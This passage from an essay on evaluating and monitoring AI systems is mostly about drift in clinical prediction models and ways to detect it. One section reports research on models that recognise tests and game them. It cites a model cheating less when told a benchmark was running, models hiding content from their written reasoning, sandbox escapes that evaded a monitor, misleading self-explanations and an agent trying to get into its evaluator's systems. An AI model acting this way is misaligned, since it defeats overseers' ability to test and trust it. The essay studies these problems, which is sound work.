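There is a limit to what any method can recover, though. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that for every possible detector

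AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the human and the machine give to any set of texts. With a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUC is about 0.88. With a TV of 0.1, it is about 0.60, hardly better than guessing. Longer texts usually have a larger TV because small differences add up, so an essay can be detectable even when its separate sentences are not.

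In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that labelled 26 per cent of the AI-written texts in its test set "likely AI-written", along with 9 per cent of the human-written ones. An AI-written text was about 2.9 times as likely to get the label as a human-written one (26/9). If a teacher thought beforehand that one essay in ten was AI-written, the label would raise the probability for a given essay from 10 per cent to only about 24 per cent. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

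### Models that suspect a test

All the tests described so far assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. This is a safe assumption for a logistic regression, but less so for a language model that can recognise a test. Recent models often mention that they might be being tested.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested. The two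 figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much suspicion grew. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

In the worst case, an agent that can recognise tests would remove most of the evidence they provide. Suppose an unreliable agent misbehaves in 30 per cent of ordinary situations and a reliable one never does. The unreliable agent would pass ten realistic scenarios only about 3 per cent of the time, so a clean result would be about 35 times more likely from the reliable agent. If the unreliable agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.04 × 0.30, or 1.2 per cent, of scenarios and passes all ten 89 per cent of the time. Starting from even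 odds, a clean result would then raise confidence that the agent is reliable to 53 per cent instead of 97. A clean result on 100 independent scenarios would raise it to 77 per cent, so a larger test restores some of the evidence, provided the agent really doesn't suspect a test in the remaining cases.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't establish that worst case. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it otherwise would. The effect on behaviour has to be measured separately.

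peralice attempted one with a task that offered an easy opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt opened with a sentence stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57 to 53 per cent. An evaluator who announced the test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

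OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change success rates, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved them substantially in opposite directions.

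These two results may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured. If so, the main danger is that the model guesses the purpose of a test, rightly or wrongly. Passes and fails both become less informative, because a bad model may pass if it guesses right and a good model may fail if it guesses wrong.

Measurements of suspicion can decay in the same way. Evaluators who look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning can find it only if the model writes it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that UK AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40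 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. If the 96 per cent figure dropped to 10 in the next model, evaluators would have to find out whether the suspicion had gone or had only become harder to see.

A monitoring log with no alerts is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, 45 per cent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence &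 Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Changing standards for medical models

In medicine, indicators have become weaker evidence mainly because researchers began to want evidence for different claims. EuroSCORE's AUC stayed at about 0.8 even as the model came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred. A good AUC is therefore almost no evidence that a model's probabilities are right, and showing that requires a calibration result.

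Good calibration is only limited evidence that a model is useful. If every patient has a predicted risk close to the average, the predictions can be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor choose whom to treat. Net benefit is better evidence, but it assumes that doctors act on the model's alarms and that the treatment works. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that models with good benchmark results have rarely improved patient outcomes or made work more efficient when researchers tested them prospectively.

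Their review also lists the main guidelines for publishing such evidence.

| Guideline | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Plans for trials of AI, and reports of their results |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early pilots, including how clinicians work with the system |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Development and validation of prediction models, including calibration |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Risk of bias in studies of prediction models |
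| STARD-AI | 2025 | Accuracy of diagnostic tests that use AI |

Guidelines for trials came before calibration checks became routine, so the field did not move steadily from ranking to calibration to trials. As late as 2026, a review of models for resistant infections found that fewer than a quarter of the studies had assessed calibration. The guidelines do change how a reader can interpret a paper that omits calibration. The omission is weak evidence about the model when few researchers report calibration, but once journals expect it, a reader may reasonably wonder why it is missing.

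Randomised trials are the strongest evidence that using a model helps patients. In a conventional trial, a model that helps as much as the researchers hoped has about an 80 per cent chance of a positive result, and a useless one has about a 2.5 per cent chance. A positive result is therefore about 32 times as likely if the model helps that much as if it is useless, which would turn even odds into 97 per cent confidence. A trial can provide this evidence even if nobody understands how the model works. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* discusses Alex London's argument that doctors likewise know from trials that many drugs work, even though the drugs' mechanisms are poorly understood.

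A Swedish-led trial of breast cancer screening included 80,033 women. Either two people read each woman's mammogram, or one person read it with an AI system. The first results showed similar rates of cancer detection and significantly less work for staff with AI. These results were good evidence about detection and workload, but they could not yet show whether women screened with AI would be as healthy in the long term, so the trial continued.

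The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to time. A tablet sold ten years after its trial contains the same molecule, but a supplier may have updated a model several times before its trial is published. Fosset and colleagues argue that trial results can therefore be out of date by the time they are published. A model can also stay accurate but stop helping if clinicians change their routines and no longer act on its alerts. The trial result would still hold for the process the researchers tested, but the hospital would no longer be running that process.

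### A bad test or a bad system?

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to lose a justified belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater only removes the support for it. If a hospital discovers that a test of its model was worthless, it has an undercutting defeater. It loses the test's support for believing the model is good, but it hasn't learned that the model is bad.

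The hospital in the earlier example began with even odds that its model was reliable and became 90 per cent confident after the model passed a test. If it learns that unreliable models pass the test just as often as reliable ones, the weight of the pass is 1, so its confidence returns to 50 per cent and it needs a better test. If the test was sound but the model then gets 12 of its next 40 cases wrong, the hospital's confidence falls to about 2 per cent, assuming reliable models are right 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 75 per cent. It then needs a different model.

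The hospital might stop using the model in either case, because fifty per cent confidence is too low for a decision about surgery, and if most models of that kind fail, confidence would have started well below that. But a run of errors would give the hospital a particular reason to recall past patients, which the discovery that the test was worthless would not.

It is easy to mistake a problem with the system for a problem with the indicator. When peralice ran a set of honesty tests on Fable 5.2, the automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. Based on the model's own explanations, peralice first thought these were false alarms caused by bugs in the graders. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered, so the flags were evidence of a problem with the model.

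A faulty test can produce good evidence about something it was not meant to measure. UK AISI once accidentally made a test of hacking ability impossible to solve, so the model's failure showed nothing about its ability. But while trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service and tried to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. This behavior was good evidence about whether such an agent would stay within its limits.

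### Do most indicators last?

Durán expects most indicators to last, partly because, historically, practices with visible success tend to survive and programmers learn to avoid the ones that failed.

The cases here fit Durán's view better than they might seem to, because that view is about kinds of practice. Comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes is as sensible as it was 50 years ago, even though a particular question set, detector or version of a guideline becomes outdated. When models' scores on MMLU neared the maximum, researchers wrote a harder exam on the same principle, and the medical guidelines kept the AUC and added to it.

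That doesn't help a hospital much, however, because it relies on a particular result from a particular test. A validation from 2021 can become weaker evidence even if validation remains a sound practice.

An indicator can also stop being good evidence because it worked well. Once buyers and journals rely on a test, developers have a reason to optimise for it, its questions circulate, and unreliable systems start to pass. This complicates Durán's historical argument, which assumes that a practice survives because it works. The indicators most likely to last are those that are hard to optimise for, such as outcomes in a national death register that the developer never sees in advance.

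Test awareness is the hardest case for Durán because it affects a whole kind of indicator. Researchers can replace a saturated test with a new one, but a model that recognises artificial situations may recognise the new test too. Hsu and Arnesen's response is to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, so deciding how much weight to give a safety test requires evidence from real use.

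## How can a loss of reliability be detected?

A hospital can judge a model most directly by comparing its predictions with what happened to each patient. The main difficulty is then telling a real decline from chance variation. When outcomes come late or not at all, the hospital has to look for indirect signs, such as a change in its patients or in the model's outputs, which can be misleading.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

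The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were right on average. EuroSCORE's ratio in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years.

Over short periods the ratio is noisy. If a hospital expects 25 readmissions in a month, chance alone will usually put the ratio between about 0.6 and 1.4. The ratio can also be close to 1 when the predictions are poor. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 10 per cent risk and another 500 a 30 per cent risk, but everyone's true risk is 20 per cent. The model predicts 200 events and about 200 occur, so the ratio is close to 1 even though every prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

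The integrated calibration index averages the size of the gap between predicted and observed risk, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used it to track predictions of 28-day survival among 34,912 patients with COVID-19 in a New York hospital group. They calculated the index over a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and treated any value above 0.03 as a reason to update the model.

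Without updates, the index for the main model rose from 0.047 at first validation to 0.119 among later patients, while the AUC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758. Survival had risen by 12 percentage points, from 77 to 89 per cent, which is about the size of the model's prediction error among the later patients. Part of the change may reflect differences between hospitals, since the first validation used one hospital and the later data came from twelve. The index was also already above the alarm limit at the first validation, before the model had much time to drift.

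### Two models in live use

Like most researchers who study drift, Levy and colleagues used stored records. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) instead examined predictions that two models had made in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. LACE+ predicts readmission within 30 days, and VSAIL predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days.

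The monthly O:E ratio for LACE+ from January 2018 to March 2022 showed no significant trend for two and a half years, but may have been falling in the last year. The model could have started to overestimate the risk, or the hospital could have become better at preventing readmissions. Because LACE+ is a tool for measuring quality of care, a lower ratio may be a sign of better care. Some patients may also have been readmitted to a different hospital, which Vanderbilt's records would miss.

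Researchers monitored VSAIL by tracking the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff have to assess to find one who has the outcome. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the number jumped, and the median from then on was 136. The share of correct alarms had therefore dropped from about 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. This happened because the medical center had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, the median was still only 22.

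The prediction process had changed even though the model hardly had. A hospital that saw only the figure of 136 might have replaced a model that still worked as well as before. If it had looked only at the original patients, it would have missed that staff now had to assess seven times as many people for each one they found. Davis and colleagues think the higher number may still be acceptable, depending on each clinic's costs and benefits.

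### A CUSUM chart

Unlike a monthly graph, a control chart has a preset limit for how large a jump should concern a hospital. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up the evidence for a particular decline case by case. Hospitals have long used it to monitor surgeons.

Suppose a model normally gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and the hospital wants to know if the error rate rises to 10 per cent. For each case, the chart adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at the higher rate:

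- an error adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693
- a correct output adds ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

The total never goes below zero, and the hospital investigates when it reaches a threshold such as 4. Six errors in a row would be enough to reach 4, but more often the total rises unevenly, because it takes about 13 correct outputs to offset one error.

At the normal error rate, 20 cases contain an average of one error and 19 correct outputs, which together lower the total by about 0.33, so it keeps returning to zero. At the higher rate, each case adds an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 ≈ 0.021 to the total. The alarm then comes after about 160 cases on average. This is fewer than the roughly 190 cases found by dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.021, because early runs of correct outputs can't push the total below zero.

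The floor also keeps years of good results from hiding a recent decline, as they do in an all-time average, because good results on a CUSUM chart can't accumulate and offset later bad ones.

The threshold determines the balance between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this balance using the average run length, which is the average number of cases before an alarm, and recommends a long run length when nothing has changed and a short one when performance has worsened. The table gives approximate values for the hospital example.

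| Threshold | Cases between false alarms | Cases until an alarm after the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 160 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 210 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about a third as frequent and adds only about 50 cases to the delay. The right threshold depends on the volume of predictions. With 20 predictions a month, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 17 years but a delay of eight months. With 2,000 a month, the same threshold gives a delay of two or three days but a false alarm every two months, so a busy hospital can use a higher one.

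The chart takes longer to detect a change smaller than the one it was set up for. If the error rate rose only to 7 per cent, the alarm would take on average more than three times as long as for a rise to 10 per cent.

When patients' risks differ, a risk-adjusted CUSUM uses each patient's predicted risk of death, p. If the chart is set up to detect a doubling of the odds of death, each death adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the running score and each survival subtracts ln(1 + p). A death adds 0.64 if the patient's predicted risk was 5 per cent, but only 0.29 if it was 50 per cent, because the second death is less surprising.

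This adjustment doesn't keep the false-alarm rate constant. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that false alarms became more frequent as the average risk score fell. Unless it resets the threshold, a hospital that starts to admit healthier patients may therefore see more alarms even if the quality of its predictions hasn't changed.

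### Small groups of patients

An average can hide a decline that affects only some patients, so the hospital also needs to check groups separately. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, the hospital needs predictions for about 1,600 patients to collect the 160 cases required for that group's chart. At 20 predictions a month, that takes almost seven years.

Lowering the threshold for small groups would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. Running overlapping charts for age, sex and hospital ward would do the same, because each patient would count in several charts. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their monitoring through the networks they already use to exchange patient records. This would provide more cases, but averaging across hospitals could hide a fault in one hospital's scanner.

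When a model predicts several diseases, an average over all of them can hide a change in its performance on one. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues increased the share of chest X-rays from one hospital site in their test data. Performance measures averaged over all diseases changed by less than 3 per cent, while the scores for individual diseases were more sensitive to the shift.

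### Late, missing and altered outcomes

None of these checks can be done until outcomes are known. If a model predicts whether an event will happen within a year and the hospital makes 20 predictions a month, the CUSUM chart in the example would take about 20 months to detect a doubled error rate, including 12 months of waiting for the first outcome. By then the model would have made about 400 predictions at the higher error rate.

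Some charts save time by counting each failure when it happens instead of waiting for the year to end. *CGR-CUSUM* compares such charts with an ordinary CUSUM on data about failed implants and reports that the ordinary chart was generally a year behind. But the faster charts missed two hospitals that the ordinary chart had flagged and flagged one or two others that it hadn't. The two kinds of chart respond to different patterns of failure, so a faster chart isn't necessarily a replacement for the ordinary one.

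Other outcomes are never recorded. If a doctor doesn't order a blood test, the hospital may not find out whether the patient had the disease. If doctors mostly test the patients the model flags, the hospital may not find out about the cases the model missed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Patients with the disease | 60 | 40 |
| Share tested | 90% | 10% |
| Cases on record | 54 | 4 |

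The model catches 60 per cent of cases, but in the record it appears to catch 54 out of 58, or 93 per cent. If the hospital knows how likely each patient was to have the test, it can weight the recorded cases to make up for the unrecorded ones. Dividing the 54 caught cases by their 0.9 chance of being tested, and the 4 missed cases by their 0.1 chance, gives the correct totals of 60 and 40. However, the estimate of 40 depends on only four patients, so one recorded case more or fewer would change it by 10.

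The weights are also wrong if doctors chose whom to test by unrecorded signs. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in wealthier areas, who may be more likely to have a recorded diagnosis because they can attend appointments more easily. Its method estimates each person's chance of having a label and makes no assumption about how good the classifier is, but it relies on a correct model of who gets labelled.

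Missing outcomes and changes in the patient population can also occur together. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines this with intensive-care data from several hospitals, where outcomes such as a raised troponin level were available only if clinicians ordered the test within a set period. Correcting for only one problem could give a wrong estimate of how well a model would perform in a new hospital.

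Treatment can change the outcomes. If it prevents half of the predicted heart attacks, as in the earlier example, the O:E ratio is 0.5. A model that overestimates the risk can produce the same ratio, so the hospital can't tell from a chart which has happened unless it also records who received treatment or keeps a randomised hold-out.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A hospital without outcome data can still monitor the model's inputs, outputs and confidence scores. Guan and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to measure how much recent data differ from an earlier reference set and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. For example, the average age of patients might rise, or the share of patients the model flags might double.

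None of these measurements can detect every kind of failure. Suppose a model flags everyone with a shadow on their X-ray and always reports 90 per cent confidence. In both worlds below, it receives the same 1,000 X-rays.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shadow | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, patients with the disease | 450 | 300 |
| Patients without a shadow | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, patients with the disease | 50 | 200 |
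| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 60% |

Worlds A and B differ only in P(y|x), the chance of disease given what the X-ray shows. Their inputs, outputs and confidence are identical, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer in both worlds. It would detect nothing if the hospital moved from A to B. Better software can't fix this, because the data don't contain the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

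A method can work without labels only if it assumes something about P(y|x). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this claim for models that output a set of possible answers, showing that useful guarantees for every class require a restriction on how inputs relate to outcomes in the new data.

The same change in alarm rate can imply different things about reliability, depending on what is assumed to have stayed the same. The alarm in the earlier label-shift example flagged 24 per cent of patients when 20 per cent had the disease. Suppose it now flags only 13.5 per cent. If sick and healthy patients still look the way they did (a label shift), the disease must have fallen from 20 to 5 per cent of patients, and only 30 per cent of alarms are correct. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely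 to have the disease as before, about 13.5 per cent of patients have it and 67 per cent of alarms are still correct. A change in the inputs must mean a change in disease frequency if P(x|y), the distribution of inputs among sick and among healthy patients, is fixed, but it need not if P(x|y) can change. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) sets out such conditions for tests that combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones.

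### Alarms that don't mean harm

Monitoring without labels can also raise an alarm when the predictions are fine. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two measurements. If the first rises by 5 and the second falls by 5, a test on the inputs will detect the change, but every prediction will stay the same.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested two chest X-ray classifiers that each turn an image into 1,024 numbers and then combine those numbers into outputs. They deliberately changed the numbers in ways that cancelled out, so every output stayed the same. A monitor that tracked a summary of the numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor that tracked the outputs raised none.

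They then altered real images in 30 ways, including different amounts of blur, noise and rotation. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of the tests and the output monitor in 52 per cent. A hospital that wanted to detect any change would prefer the first. But its signal was no better than a simple average at predicting how much the classifiers' probabilities had worsened. The shift in the average output probability cut the prediction error by more than half.

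No signal was best for every kind of harm. A signal from the 1,024 numbers best predicted losses in AUC, while the shift in average probability predicted them worse than the simple average did. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' minimum standard for AUC on these images, and the alterations were artificial. Two other models that met the standard produced the same separation between detectable changes and changed outputs, so weak classifiers probably don't explain it.

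Kore and colleagues studied a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19, in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A monitor that combined images and model outputs detected the change after a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed stable. Kore and colleagues see such an alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model, particularly if fresh labels are expensive, although it could also be called a false alarm. Their view seems right as long as the hospital doesn't treat the alarm itself as evidence that the model has failed.

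Such monitors also need a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, comparing samples of 4,000 images revealed a 40 per cent increase, but comparing samples of 500 never gave a significant result. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. At a very large hospital, however, the tests can detect differences too small to matter to any patient.

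### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's current accuracy instead of only detecting a change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several, including importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble current patients. Suppose a model is right for 95 per cent of patients under 60 and 80 per cent of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 30 to 60 per cent, importance weighting lowers the estimated accuracy from 90.5 to 86 per cent. The new estimate is correct if the model's accuracy within each age group hasn't changed, but this can't be checked with unlabelled data.

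Other methods use the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, and neural networks are often overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects the confidence separately for each class and combines several confidence scores. MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, and its estimates were accurate on natural and medical images under various changes in how the images were made. In the two-world example, its accuracy estimate would still be 90 per cent in both worlds.

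*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that generates many slightly different versions of a model, all plausible given the training data. On patients similar to those in the training data, these versions mostly agree with the original model. If they disagree with it much more often on new patients, the training data probably contain little information about such patients, and D3M raises an alarm.

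They tested it on three datasets where models were already known to do worse on the new data, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| New data | Detected with 10 unlabelled cases | Detected with 50 unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| A new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% |

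The heart disease results varied widely from run to run. In another test on hospital records, a model that predicted death within 14 days hardly got worse after 2018, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on adults up to age 52 and then added older patients, performance dropped and D3M detected the drop. The theory behind the method assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, so these successes don't carry over to a new treatment or a redefined disease.

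### Monitoring X-ray tools at two hospital trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring system in a simulation at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 stored images at one site and 564 at the other. The system was federated, meaning each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results. It had no true diagnoses to compare the tools' findings with, so it monitored the images, the findings and how often staff agreed with those findings.

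At the first site, the system marked 78 of the 898 images as unusual. Most of these had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient, so the marks could be useful for quality control. But the total is weak evidence of whether the images had changed, because the researchers had set the limit from those same images, slightly above the value that 90 per cent of them fell below. A limit set this way would mark somewhat under 10 per cent of almost any collection.

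Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, to check whether the odds that a tool would report each finding had doubled or halved. Most charts stayed stable, and four gave a signal. Each chart had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each direction, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts. At that rate, eighty one-directional tests would produce four false alarms on average.

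Staff agreement with the tools was the only measure available from both sites. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first site, but at the second the fitted rate rose from about 70 per cent to 83 per cent by the tenth session. No individual reader's agreement rate crossed the control limits. Readers at the second site may have become too willing to accept the tool's results, or may have learned when those results were right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without true diagnoses.

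The researchers lost the rest of the second site's monitoring data because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract it too late. A hospital could lose evidence the same way, especially if it discovers a fault months after the first bad prediction.

### Expert review of a random sample

To tell world A from world B, someone has to find out which patients have the disease. A hospital can do this regularly for a small random sample, for example by having radiologists reread 200 X-rays a month. With a 10 per cent error rate, the standard error of one month's estimate would be about 2 percentage points. Because the sample is random, it includes patients whom the model didn't flag and whose doctors saw no reason to investigate.

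The reviewers should give their own diagnosis before they see the model's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. They also need a reference standard they can apply consistently. If two radiologists disagree about 10 per cent of X-rays, their review can't reliably show whether the model's error rate has moved from 5 to 7 per cent. A review of old records also can't recover the result of a test that nobody performed, so for some outcomes the hospital would have to offer the test to a random sample of current patients.

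A random sample is inefficient for rare diseases. If 2 per cent of patients have the disease, a random sample of 200 X-rays will contain only about four cases. The hospital can review more of the flagged patients and weight the results to correct for this, but missed cases will remain hard to find among the many unflagged patients.

The sample used to check the model also has to match the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can invalidate an evaluation if the hospital doesn't adjust how it samples. Suppose a model is right for 95 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women, and nine in ten patients are men. A review with the same proportions gives an accuracy of 93 per cent. If women later make up half of the patients, the model's accuracy falls to 85 per cent, but a review that still samples nine men for every woman will give 93 per cent.

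Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of a small sample by adding many unlabelled cases. A second model supplies provisional labels for those cases, and the expert labels correct its bias. In the simplest version,

estimated error rate = error rate by provisional labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by provisional labels) on the expert-labelled cases.

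Suppose the second model's provisional labels give an error rate of 8 per cent on the unlabelled cases. On the expert-labelled cases they give 9 per cent, but the true rate for those cases is 12 per cent. The corrected estimate for the unlabelled cases is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 per cent. If the experts' cases are a random sample of current ones, this estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better model makes the estimate less noisy.

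Their method also accounts for repeated checking. An ordinary test, repeated often enough, will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, as will a CUSUM chart with a fixed threshold. Their method uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks. The experiments below generally set this limit at 25 per cent and used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step.

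| Task | Step at which the error became excessive | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| A language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a monitor that uses no labels and also limits false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that it relies on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check. On the image task, it raised no alarm during the experiment.

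The improvement over true labels alone was modest, and both methods were slow. The questions became harder at step 200, and the combined method needed about 300 expert labels to detect the change. One reason is that it tests the average error since monitoring began, and a long period of accurate predictions keeps that average low. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a hospital can't conclude that its model is still reliable just because the monitor hasn't raised an alarm.

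## When should a system be re-validated, and what should follow?

A hospital needs to retest its model from time to time, even if no alarm has gone off. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", because patients and methods of measurement differ between hospitals and change over time. A validation study therefore shows only how the model performed in one place and period. They write that every model has an "expiration date", although usually nobody states it.

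Researchers tested one model, which predicts hospital deaths from COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, and about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. Judging by the spread of the results, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new group of patients could be from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might therefore predict about four times the true number of deaths in one hospital and about half the true number in another.

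Van Calster and colleagues argue that no amount of testing makes a prediction model "validated", but they accept that good, recent results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, and they want more validation studies. They object to concluding that a model works in general because it worked in particular places. They recommend a local study before a hospital starts to use a model, and cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 3 per cent of patients die, a study needs about 3,300 operations to include 100 deaths.

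### Three reasons to test again

A hospital can re-validate a model when enough time has passed, after a known change, or when a monitor raises an alarm.

With a fixed schedule, nobody has to watch for changes, but a change may go untested for months. If a hospital tests its model every January and buys a new scanner in February, the model could misread images for eleven months before the next test. If nothing changes all year, the hospital still pays for the January test, which finds no new problems.

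The right interval depends on how fast the model decays and what a test costs. Suppose that each re-validation and repair costs C, and that the monthly harm from drift starts at zero after a repair and grows by r every month. With T months between repairs, the average monthly cost is about C/T + rT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2C/r).

With C at £20,000 and r at £500, the best interval is about nine months. If the model decayed four times as fast, the interval would only halve. r is hard to estimate because a hospital can learn it only from earlier checks. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) develops a more detailed method of this kind, which uses past recalibrations to forecast how outdated a model's parameters will become and accounts for labelled cases costing more than unlabelled ones.

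Using known events as a trigger for review allows a hospital to act before anyone is harmed. Yousef and colleagues advise pathology departments to assess the impact of any change in scanner, staining, workflow, software or model and, where warranted, to re-validate before switching the tool back on. News about the evidence, such as a new disease definition or the discovery that a benchmark's questions had leaked, should also count as an event. But this trigger misses gradual changes, such as the decade-long fall in deaths after heart surgery that made EuroSCORE outdated. It also misses events that nobody reports, such as a laboratory's switch to new calibrators.

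An alarm can catch gradual and unreported changes, but only in what the monitor measures. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* suggests, as one possibility, updating a model when its c-statistic worsens by more than 5 per cent. That rule would probably never have triggered an update to EuroSCORE, which still ranked patients by risk as well as before while its probabilities became inaccurate. Similarly, a monitor that scores a sepsis model against the old definition of sepsis will not detect the change when doctors adopt a new one.

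Because the gaps differ, it makes sense to use all three triggers and re-validate at whichever comes first.

### From a small correction to a new model

If the new test finds a problem, the possible repairs range from changing one number to giving up the model.

| Repair | What changes | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | One number | All risks are too high or too low by a similar factor in the odds |
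| Adjust intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions are also too extreme, or not extreme enough |
| Refit | Every weight | Some risk factors matter more or less than before |
| Add predictors | The list of inputs | Something new affects the outcome |
| Replace | The whole model | The old design no longer suits the task |
| Retire | The model goes out of use | No available model is good enough, or the task makes no sense |

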